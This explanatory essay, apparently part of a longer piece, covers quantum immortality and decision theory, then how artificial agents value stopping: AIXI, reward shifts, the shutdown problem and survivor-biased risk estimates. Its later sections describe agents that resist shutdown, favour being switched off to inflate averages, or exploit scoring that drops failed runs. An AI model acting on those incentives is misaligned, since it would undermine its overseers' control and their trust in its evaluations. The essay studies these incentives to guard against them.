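Turchin's example of a future anthropic shadow is a war over Taiwan, which could slow AI by cutting off the supply of chips. Turchin suggests that if branches with a war have more survivors, an observer who will survive may already see signs of war. Suppose a war has a probability of 10%, and humanity survives with a probability of 50% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. After the danger has passed, about 53% of survivors will remember a war, but the chance of war beforehand is still 10%. Another commenter compares quantum immortality to a genie who truthfully tells you that you will be immortal, which would be a reason to expect war. The comparison fails because the genie rules out futures in which you die, and many worlds does not.

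Turchin's follow-up, *Quantum immortality and AI risk*, considers the possibility that AI kills everyone except the observer. The survivor might be living in the ruins after the AI failed to kill them, or the AI might be keeping them as a hostage. In an even worse case, the AI keeps many people alive to suffer. So someone who expects to survive a catastrophe has no reason to expect a good life afterward.

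### How updateless decision theory treats the bet

Because UDT never updates its weights, it doesn't have to decide whether the sleeper's confidence should be 10% or 93.4%. It only needs to know the terms of the bet. Suppose a ticket costs £x and pays £1 if the guess was right, and the agent treats its ignorance of the digit as it would a ten-sided die. (This is a simplification, because Dai left uncertainty about mathematics as an unsolved problem.)

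If only survivors pay and collect, the ticket is worth:

0.1(1 − x) − (0.9/128)x

This is positive when x is less than about £0.934. If the bet goes ahead whatever happens, with the agent's family paying or collecting when the agent is dead, the ticket is worth:

0.1(1 − x) − 0.9x

Now the agent should pay no more than £0.10, assuming it cares equally about the money in both cases. The two prices come from the same weights, but the survivors' bet leaves out most of the people who guessed wrong. The agent can therefore buy at £0.90 without believing that it has discovered a digit of pi.

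Nesov argues in the forum discussion that once we know which branches exist, there is no further fact about whether quantum immortality is true, and we only have to decide how to weigh the consequences across the branches. Turchin worries that this is circular if someone designed the decision theory to avoid the problem. He also thinks a selfish agent could still favour roulette under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcomes you would expect if you learned you had taken it. But the two ticket prices don't depend on rejecting immortality. Turchin also considers replacing the sleeper with ten agents who each guess a different digit, and agrees that a survivor should bet on having guessed correctly. He thinks the real disagreement is over whether an agent should regard its falling measure as a partial death.

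The same method applies to Tegmark's surviving player. Suppose a UDT agent that uses the total-measure rule starts with 10% confidence in many worlds, survives ten rounds, and can then bet on the theory. If many worlds is true, the branches in which the agent bets have a total weight of 1/1,024. If it is false, the agent has a 1/1,024 probability of surviving to bet. These factors cancel, so the agent should bet at its original odds of 1 to 9. Even Mallah's lone observer, who has good reason to become more confident in many worlds, should still bet at the original odds.

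## Judging plans that make sure at least one branch survives

If some continuation survives whatever an agent does, its survival gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. But some plans might affect whether any continuation survives, or how evenly survival is spread over the branches. These differences could matter to an agent who values each additional surviving branch less than the one before. Such an agent would prefer certain survival in half the branches to an even chance of surviving in all or none of them.

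### Quantum coins for important decisions

In *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sempere (2022) proposed a plan of this kind for the whole of humanity. Sempere suggested settling some high-stakes decisions by quantum randomness, so that different branches take different courses and don't all meet the same end. Unlike the lottery that killed everyone on Earth, which created the danger itself, this plan only tries to spread existing dangers more evenly.

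Choosing the colour of a house by quantum randomness would achieve nothing, because an asteroid or a pandemic would be just as deadly in both branches. The decision has to be big enough to change the danger. One of Sempere's examples is a large foundation deciding whether to invest in the AI company OpenAI. Another approach is to add quantum randomness wherever possible, perhaps through a popular website that supplies random numbers, in the hope that some of it makes a difference. Sempere reports that ESPR, a summer programme, chose some of its students by quantum randomness around 2019.

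Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of destroying humanity, and a quantum coin flip splits the future into two equal branches that face the danger independently. The chance that humanity is destroyed in both is 25%, so the chance that it survives in at least one is 75%. As Sempere acknowledges, nobody inside a branch is any safer, because humanity still has a 50% chance of being destroyed in each one.

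The two halves don't have to be fully independent. If r is the correlation between their fates:

chance that at least one half survives = 0.75 − 0.25r

With the painted house, r is 1 and the chance stays at 50%. With independent halves, r is 0 and the chance is 75%. The chance reaches 100% when r is −1, meaning one course is fatal exactly when the other is safe.

### Two AI policies, one of them dangerous

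A commenter on the post gave an example close to this last case. The United States can either speed up AI research or not. One policy is safe and the other brings a 98% chance of catastrophe, but nobody knows which is which. If the 98% is spread over branches, the wrong policy leaves a surviving measure of 0.02.

If an ordinary coin lands the same way in every branch, all of humanity follows the same policy. The surviving measure is then 1 or 0.02, with equal chance. Simply picking a policy would give the same odds. With a quantum coin, half the weight gets each policy, and the surviving measure is certain:

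(1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0.02) = 0.51

The average for the ordinary coin is also 0.51, so an agent that values survival in proportion to measure has no preference. Now suppose value is the square root of surviving measure, which rises steeply at first and then more slowly:

Ordinary coin: (1/2 × √1) + (1/2 × √0.02) ≈ 0.57

Quantum coin: √0.51 ≈ 0.71

This agent prefers the quantum coin. The commenter compares the choice to choosing between betting $100 on red in roulette and betting $50 each on red and black. The average result is the same, but the second option removes most of the variation.

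Sempere warns that adding randomness does harm when we already know which option is best. The harm is large even when the evidence is only moderate. If one policy is 60% likely to be the safe one, following it gives an expected surviving measure of 0.608, while a fair quantum coin gives 0.51. The square-root agent scores these options at about 0.66 and 0.71, so it would toss the coin and lower everyone's chance of survival by almost 10 percentage points. It would prefer the coin until it was about 67% confident that one policy was the safe one.

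### Uncertainty that already branches

The quantum coin helps in this example because the same policy is safe in every branch. If instead a future quantum event determines which policy is safe, each policy will be safe in half the branches and dangerous in the other half. The surviving measure is then 0.51 without a coin, and tossing one doesn't increase it.

Another commenter constructed a pure case of uncertainty that doesn't branch, using two fixed numbers, A and B, each a million binary digits long. If a quantum coin lands heads, catastrophe follows only if A is the product of exactly two primes. If it lands tails, catastrophe follows only if B is. Arithmetic is the same in every branch, so without the coin everyone's fate in all branches would depend on the same number.

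The same commenter doubted that the real future is much like this. Quantum effects influence the jostling of molecules, which affects how a long coin toss lands, when brain cells fire, and how DNA is shuffled when the body makes eggs and sperm. Different branches will therefore soon contain different people, who will make different decisions. Within a few centuries at most, the branches' histories should diverge substantially, even if nobody tosses a quantum coin.

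Sempere later added the point about DNA to the post, along with another objection: with so many branches, one more deliberate split is extremely unlikely to decide whether any survive. Sempere was "no longer as excited" about the idea. The defence in the discussion was that almost every branch may end up facing some dangers, and that escaping them without help could take very strange coincidences. For example, the first few researchers able to build a dangerous AI might all die of aneurysms before anyone else noticed the problem.

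Under many worlds, strange coincidences almost certainly let at least one branch survive whatever we do, but they don't save a substantial share of the weight. An agent satisfied by a single branch therefore has little reason to spread the risk with a quantum coin, and an agent that values all branches equally gains nothing from doing so. The coin is worth considering only if value is still rising steeply at the share of branches we already expect to survive.

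### Should the first survivors count for more?

The argument for value that levels off is that something precious would still exist somewhere. One participant in the discussion compared humanity to the *Mona Lisa*, since a perfect duplicate would be worth less than the original. Another preferred the example of a family held hostage, where a relative might care both whether at least one of them survives and how many do.

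A more theoretical defence starts from Price's view that a rational agent may rank whole quantum states in its own way. Such an agent can care about the distribution of good outcomes across branches, and needn't just add them up by weight. Price suggests that it might be inclined to play lotteries, accepting small losses for most of its descendants to ensure that one of them wins the jackpot.

The main objection is that people matter equally whichever branch they are in. Under the square-root rule, raising the surviving measure from 0.02 to 0.12 adds about 0.20 to the score, but raising it from 0.90 to 1 adds only about 0.05. The same measure of people, with equally good lives, counts four times as much in the first case because fewer others survive in branches they will never see. This is hard to justify to the people concerned. A person's life is no less valuable to them because someone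 similar exists elsewhere, whereas a painting's rarity is part of its value to collectors. The hostage example is a better comparison, but a surviving child can comfort the rest of the family, while a survivor in another branch can't comfort anyone in this one.

The first commenter raised a further problem. The quantum coin guarantees that humanity survives in some branches, but it also guarantees a catastrophe in others. If it is good in itself that something precious exists at all, it may be equally bad in itself that a catastrophe happens at all. Suppose the agent subtracts the square root of the measure lost to catastrophe:

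Ordinary coin: 0.571 − (1/2 × √0.98) ≈ 0.08

Quantum coin: 0.714 − √0.49 ≈ 0.01

The preference reverses, and the agent would rather keep a chance of avoiding catastrophe everywhere. This calculation lets good and bad level off separately, which *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to achieve a near-best future, describes as more natural than combining them first. It also treats catastrophe as bad in itself, which is plausible if the catastrophe involves great suffering. Someone who sees painless extinction only as the absence of future good would subtract nothing and could still prefer the quantum coin.

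### If survivors already exist elsewhere

The case for a quantum coin is much weaker in a big world. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that if space is infinite, as inflation predicts, every physically possible history happens infinitely many times. If our civilisation were destroyed this century, infinitely many others exactly like it up to that point would carry on.

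They say that whether this should make us less worried about extinction depends on why we were worried. Someone who feared that the universe would no longer contain anything like humanity was relying on a false assumption, but someone who cares about particular people has no reason to worry less. A father who sees his daughter crying will still comfort her, even if he believes that countless identical girls are crying elsewhere.

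For an agent that gives a bonus to the first survivors, those distant civilisations have already earned it, so no plan adopted here can earn it again. Distant survivors also weaken the case for guaranteeing a surviving branch when value levels off gradually. Let B be the amount of surviving humanity elsewhere, on a scale where full survival in our own branches counts as 1, and let value be the square root of the sum of B and our own surviving measure. The table shows the most surviving measure, out of 0.51, that the agent would give up to have the quantum coin instead of the ordinary one.

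| Survivors elsewhere (B) | Measure the agent would give up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.0006 |

If nobody else existed, the agent would accept a guaranteed surviving measure of about 0.33 in place of the ordinary coin. If there were a hundred times as many survivors elsewhere, it would give up almost no measure for that guarantee, because our branches would then cover only a small stretch of the smooth curve, and any such stretch is almost straight.

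*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) proves a similar result about populations. On "variable value" views, each extra life adds less value as the population grows, and the total approaches a limit. If a large enough background population exists whatever we do, these views rank our options as if each life separately contributed its welfare minus the background population's average welfare. The averaging UDT agent behaved in much the same way when it treated death as worth an average life. When lives contribute separately, the two coins tie again.

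The required size of the background depends on the options and the exact view, and the theorem gives no general figure for variable value views. But Tarsney and Thomas (2024) argue that the real background, which includes past people and animals and perhaps distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. They think it is plausibly also far larger than the total population that could ever live in the part of the universe we can affect.

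An agent could avoid this result by counting only the difference that humanity makes, so that the bonus remains even if there are survivors in distant galaxies. *No Easy Eutopia* compares this to caring about what happens inside one bubble rising from the ocean floor, however many other bubbles there are. But the essay points out that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that we should prefer an option that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness and a better chance of reaching some. An agent that dislikes uncertainty about its own contribution can reject such an option merely because it makes that contribution more variable.

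Caring about particular people doesn't justify the plan either. A father who wants his own daughter to live can ignore the distant copies, but her chance of survival is 51% with either coin. Only someone with a possible, though narrow, set of values can count the bonus. They must care that our own history continues in some branch, for reasons beyond concern for the people in it, and give no credit for identical histories elsewhere.

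### What many worlds changes about ordinary risks

Most decisions about risk don't involve a quantum coin. The philosopher David Pearce has argued that many worlds should make us extremely cautious when we make them. However carefully someone drives, they injure people in some branches, so Pearce thinks we should drive ultracautiously to keep the number of those branches as low as possible.

Vinding replies in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications* that we should aim to reduce expected suffering whether there is one world or many. Extreme caution may also prevent a person from averting greater harm. Vinding adds that unlikely accidents would also happen somewhere in a very large universe. Anyone who doesn't think the size of space should affect how they drive has no obvious reason to think quantum branches should. There may be good reasons to drive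 more slowly, but they apply equally in a single world.

*Ethics in Many Worlds* lists the opposite conclusion, that we can worry less about extinction because some branches are safe, among several muddled ideas. It proposes instead that later events matter more because there will be more branches by then. In its toy example, the number of worlds grows tenfold every day, and someone must choose between five hours at a spa today and two hours in ten days. If we count branches, the later visit provides 20 billion hours of enjoyment. But the post concedes that if the total measure of the branches stays constant, things probably "add up to normality", and five hours are again better than two. Even if branch counting were right, it would not justify worrying less about extinction, because extinction would remove all the later branches that supposedly matter most.

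If value levels off as surviving measure grows, an agent does have somewhat less reason to take precautions against extinction. Suppose a precaution lowers a branching risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. In a single world where survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, the precaution is worth 0.01. Under many worlds, with value equal to the square root of surviving measure, it is worth √0.91 − √0.90, or about 0.005, so the agent should be willing to spend only about half as much on it. But this discount also assumes that no one survives elsewhere. If B, the measure of survivors elsewhere, is 100, the precaution is again worth about 1% of the difference between full survival here and none, as in a single world.

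## How an artificial agent should count outcomes in which it stops running

The choice between the two scoring rules also arises without quantum coins or parallel universes. Anyone who trains or tests an artificial agent over many runs must either include the runs that end early in the average, which amounts to the total-measure rule, or leave them out, which amounts to the survivor-only rule.

### Leaving out the failed runs

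In an invented example, an agent can choose a risky action or a safe one. The risky action ends 10% of runs with a return of 0 and otherwise returns 12. The safe action always returns 11.

| Runs in the average | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10.8 | 11 |
| Finished runs only | 12 | 11 |

An engineer could create the case in the second row by accident. If the software saves a score only when a run finishes, failed runs don't count toward the average score, and an agent trained to raise that average will learn to take the risk. As in quantum roulette, the average over surviving runs stays the same however high the failure rate is.

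Leaving out failed runs is harmless if the failures don't depend on the agent's choice. Suppose the risky action causes no failures, but power cuts end 10% of runs whichever action the agent takes. The averages over all runs are then 10.8 for the risky action and 9.9 for the other, so the actions rank the same as they do among finished runs. If a run went well and only its record is missing, counting it as 0 would be a mistake. A run may also achieve something before it ends. If the failed runs in the original example had already earned 7, the risky action would average 11.5 and be worth taking. Each run should therefore count for what it achieved, which the engineer has to find out.

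### Missing probability as a chance of ending

The same choice appears in the theory of ideal agents. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn to act well in any computable environment. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to study what very capable agents might do.

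AIXI's predictions have an odd feature. The probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and no general method can pick them all out in advance. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, by which they mean that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions:

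chance of ending now = 1 − Σ P(percept | history and action)

If AIXI gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and no others are possible, the remaining 0.1 is the chance that it stops running. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximising expected reward treats this 0.1 exactly as if it led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. AIXI therefore follows the total-measure rule and values everything after it stops at 0.

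Solomonoff normalisation, a standard technique, removes the gap by dividing each probability by their sum. The 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3, and the chance of ending becomes zero. Martin and colleagues call the rescaled environment "safe" because nothing in it can end the agent. The real danger is unchanged, but the agent's calculations no longer include it.

Normalising at every step hides even more of the risk than normalising once at the end. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room A, where it is safe, or room B, where it has a 90% chance of stopping at the next step. Of the agents still running after that step, about 91% are in room A. But an agent that normalises at every step gives each room a probability of 1/2 after the toss and then treats survival in room B as certain, so the probabilities stay at 1/2. The result again depends on when the agent normalises, as it did for the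 patient who slowly faded away.

### When the gap is only ignorance

The missing probability could mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, not that the agent might die. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. They describe three ways to handle it: assign a utility to histories that end, renormalise the probabilities, or treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what happens next. For the last option, they study a rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

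One of their examples shows how much depends on this choice. An agent can take action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half as much at each step, starting at 1/2. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the gap means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, by Wyeth and Hutter's calculation. We can use their definitions to work out the other two readings:

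| Meaning of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ends and gets nothing more | 1 | 2/3 |
| Nothing, so the agent rescales | 1 | 2 |
| Unknown, so the agent assumes the worst | 1 | 4/3 |

Surprisingly, assuming the worst also favours the dangerous action. The only possible rewards in this example are 1 and 2, so the worst possible continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, which is as good as playing safe. If a reward of 0 were possible, the pessimistic value would fall to 2/3. However pessimistic an agent is, it can still underestimate the danger if its list of possible outcomes doesn't include anything as bad as stopping.

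Wyeth and Hutter are right that a gap in a prediction is different from a death, so it is risky to infer how AIXI treats its own death from the mathematics alone. But when an agent can stop, as in the example with failed runs, treating the end as mere ignorance leaves out information the designer has.

### Why the zero point matters

Adding the same amount to every utility shouldn't change an agent's preferences. But shifting all of AIXI's rewards by the same amount can change its preferences, because the value of ending stays at 0. If continuing brings a reward of 0.6 at every step, the agent prefers it to ending, which brings 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing brings −0.4 at every step while ending still brings 0, so the agent prefers to end.

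Martin and colleagues prove both cases for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that would certainly end it at once. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The designer can prevent the reversal by including the end as an explicit state with its own reward and shifting that reward along with the others. In the example, the agent would then receive −1 at every step if it ended and −0.4 if it continued, so it would again prefer to continue.

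The shift does not affect an agent that normalises its predictions, because the value of ending never enters its calculations. But the agent also fails to account for the danger, so this is not much of an advantage.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that preferred to stop running would shut itself down once it was capable enough, before it had improved itself to the point of threatening people. They acknowledge that an agent trying to shut itself down could be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to stop would be difficult. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) adds that such an agent would be fairly safe but not very useful, since it would shut down without doing its work.

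Under the survivor-only rule, an agent ignores the outcomes in which it stops, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. That does not necessarily make the rule a better safeguard, because the agent would benefit from being switched off whenever a run was going badly. This would raise the average over the remaining runs, so the agent might even arrange for it to happen.

Some researchers want to remove both motives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer a productive hour to a wasted one, but has no preference between an hour and a day. The researchers measure success partly by how evenly an agent spreads its chances over the possible lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. In small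 grid-based simulations, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both evenness and usefulness. The designer, or whoever decides when to switch the agent off, still has to weigh how bad it would be if the agent stopped in the middle of an important task.

### What long survival does to an estimate of danger

An agent that values its own end correctly can still misjudge how likely that end is. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that its environment has a 10% risk of ending it at each step, and 10% confident that the environment is harmless but otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the odds in favour of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After 44 steps, the odds have fallen from 9 to 1 to about 0.087 to 1, so the agent is 92% confident that it is safe. Its estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 9% to 0.8%.

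Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As long as AIXI keeps surviving real risks, it comes to favour the rescaled, harmless version of its environment over the true one. Its estimate of the danger on the path it is taking tends to zero, whatever the real danger is. Only its own death would count as evidence for the true environment, and it can't learn from that.

The agent applies Bayes's rule correctly. If its initial beliefs are accurate, then out of 1,000 such agents, 900 start in dangerous environments and about 9 of those survive 44 steps, as do all 100 agents in harmless environments, so most of the survivors are safe. The problem arises when someone relies on the survivors alone. If all 1,000 agents were copies in the same dangerous environment, about 10 would survive, each 92% confident of being safe, while their designer would have a record of about 990 failures.

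In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that the cliff is harmless and can keep believing that jumping would be fatal. It becomes sure that it will keep running, but only because it expects to keep choosing the safe action. An agent's low estimate of its overall risk therefore doesn't show that it thinks every available action is safe. To find that out, a designer would need to check the agent's risk estimates for actions it has never taken.

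### Backups and other branches

If an artificial agent stops running, its operators may be able to restore it from a saved copy, which isn't possible for a person. Being restored affects a decision differently from surviving in another branch, though the two are easy to confuse.

In the example with failed runs, suppose a restored copy can finish the job for a return of 10, and restoring works with probability b. The average for the risky action is then:

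(0.9 × 12) + (0.1 × b × 10) = 10.8 + b

The risk is worth taking if b is more than 0.2. With a perfectly reliable backup, the risky action averages 11.8, compared with 11 for the safe action. The total-measure rule counts the restored copy because it is an ordinary consequence of the failure, in the same branch, and with a reliable backup it exists in nearly all the branches where the agent failed.

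A copy that survives in another branch adds nothing to this sum, because the sum already includes the runs that return 12, with a weight of 0.9. Adding them again to make up for the failures would count them twice. A restored copy can finish the job for people in the branch where the agent stopped, but a copy in another branch can't.

The survivor-only rule has the strange result that an agent following it would rather have no backup. The rule scores the risky action at 12 without a backup. A reliable backup lowers the score to 11.8, because every run then continues and the average includes restored copies, which do slightly worse than the others.

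Whether the restored copy is the same agent matters only if the agent cares about its own continuation. The saved file causally links the copy to the original, a link that a chance duplicate in distant space lacks, but the copy is missing everything the agent learned after the last save. An agent that only wants the job done needs to know whether the backup works, including whether the event that stops the agent could also destroy the saved file.

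### A theory that values the computations that run

An artificial agent might have many copies, or be unsure which physical objects are running its program. Kosoy and Appel (2021) propose a formal theory for such agents in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. In their theory, value attaches to the computations that the universe runs rather than directly to physical things. A selfish agent, for example, cares about the runs of its own program.

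When an infra-Bayesian agent has no basis for choosing a single probability distribution, it uses a set of them and judges each policy by its worst-case expected utility across the set. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that if the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility will be at least what it calculated.

The agent judges whether a program is running by asking, roughly, whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different output. Suppose a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1, and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The difference is 0.7, so the program is running with probability at least 0.7. The theory gives only a lower limit because a closer look at the world could always reveal more traces of the program.

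This leads to the theory's most controversial requirement, the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. The agent can't rule out that any given computation is already running somewhere, and it plans for the worst case. If it disliked a computation, it would have to assume the computation was already running, so no choice could reduce the loss.

Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Its worst outcome must be seeing neither room, and its best must be having copies that see both, even if it finds the red room horrible. For any selfish agent of this kind, death is the worst outcome and extra copies never do harm. Shifting the agent's rewards can't reverse this, although shifting AIXI's rewards can. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept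 being shut down.

However, an agent that fears death can still choose to risk it. In the value function that Kosoy and Appel suggest for selfish agents, the value is that of the best-off copy. If both branches of the original roulette are certain to run, playing scores 110, because one copy survives with the prize, and declining scores 100. This resembles Finkelstein's Optimist. Kosoy and Appel call their definition somewhat arbitrary, and the monotonicity principle allows others, including sums over different programs.

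If every possible history runs, the best-off copy exists whatever the agent does, so guaranteed survival can't favour one action over another. Kosoy and Appel point out that hypotheses with too many copies usually have little influence on the agent's policy, since "whatever you do, everything happens anyway". The agent therefore acts mainly on the hypotheses in which its choice changes what runs.

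*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to a simple agent that makes quantum measurements and records them in its memory. Several branches can run together, as under many worlds, but the theory also gives the probability that a set of branches doesn't run at all. Outcomes that are very unlikely by the Born rule probably don't run. This changes the score for roulette, because the surviving branch might not run. If there is a 30% chance that only the fatal branch runs, and death is worth 0, playing scores about 0.7 × 110 = 77. Declining scores 100, so the agent should decline. Playing is better only if that chance is below 1 in 11.

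If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the best policies under this theory do about as well over a long period as the best policies in a world with ordinary quantum probabilities. The proof doesn't cover cases where the first result is irreversible. In those cases, the theory typically gives extra weight to the better branches. Death is irreversible, so this agreement could fail in roulette.

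The monotonicity principle does not allow any world to be worse than nothing, but most people can imagine such worlds. Kosoy has called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy and Appel considered several replies, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, and that an agent can never be certain death is the end. They also thought an AI using the theory would usually serve people well, but might choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a post from April 2025, offers new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement. An agent built on these definitions could treat some computations as bad, so its designer would have to decide how bad stopping is.

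### Language models have not had the relevant test

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of how language models answer problems about quantum roulette or survival in other branches. The nearest tests are about other puzzles. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal experiment from early 2026, asked seven models about three of them. Two of the three were Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects you to leave a second box behind, and the Sleeping Beauty problem, about how confident someone should be that a coin landed heads when the toss determines how many times they wake up. All seven models gave the same answers to these two. The author asked each question only a few times and warned that the wording could have affected the results.

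*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions of this type to measure how similarly two models reason. One sample question is about identical copies who must each decide whether to cooperate.

Neither test shows how a model would count branches in which it had stopped running. A better test would adapt Kaufman's pair of lotteries so that the losing copies stop in one lottery and, in the other, continue with results that are poor but better than nothing. A model that preferred the lottery in which they stop would be reasoning in line with the survivor-only rule. But its answer to a written puzzle might not predict what it would do when it could actually be shut down.

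### Questions to ask about an agent's risk estimates

1. *Does the average include every run that started?* Compare the number of runs started with the number of scores. If some are missing, find out whether the agent's actions made them more likely to go missing.
2. *What value does stopping have, and who chose it?* Add a constant to all the rewards, including the reward for stopping. If the agent's preferences change, the value of stopping is probably fixed somewhere else in the design.
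3. *What does missing probability mean?* It could be a real chance of stopping, a lost record or a failure of the model to predict. Each needs different treatment, and rescaling to 1 hides which it is.
4. *Could the agent have recorded a failure?* If it would have stopped running, its clean record is weak evidence of safety. Look for failures in the records of other copies and of the people who run them.
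5. *What does the agent expect from actions it has never taken?* Ask for separate estimates, since a low overall risk may only mean that it plans to avoid the dangerous ones.
6. *Where would the replacement run?* Count a backup by its chance of working after this particular failure. Give no extra credit for copies in branches where the failure never happened.
7. *Does the score rise if the worst runs stop early?* Take runs with poor but worthwhile results and replace them with runs that end at once. If the score goes up, something in the calculation is dividing by the survivors.
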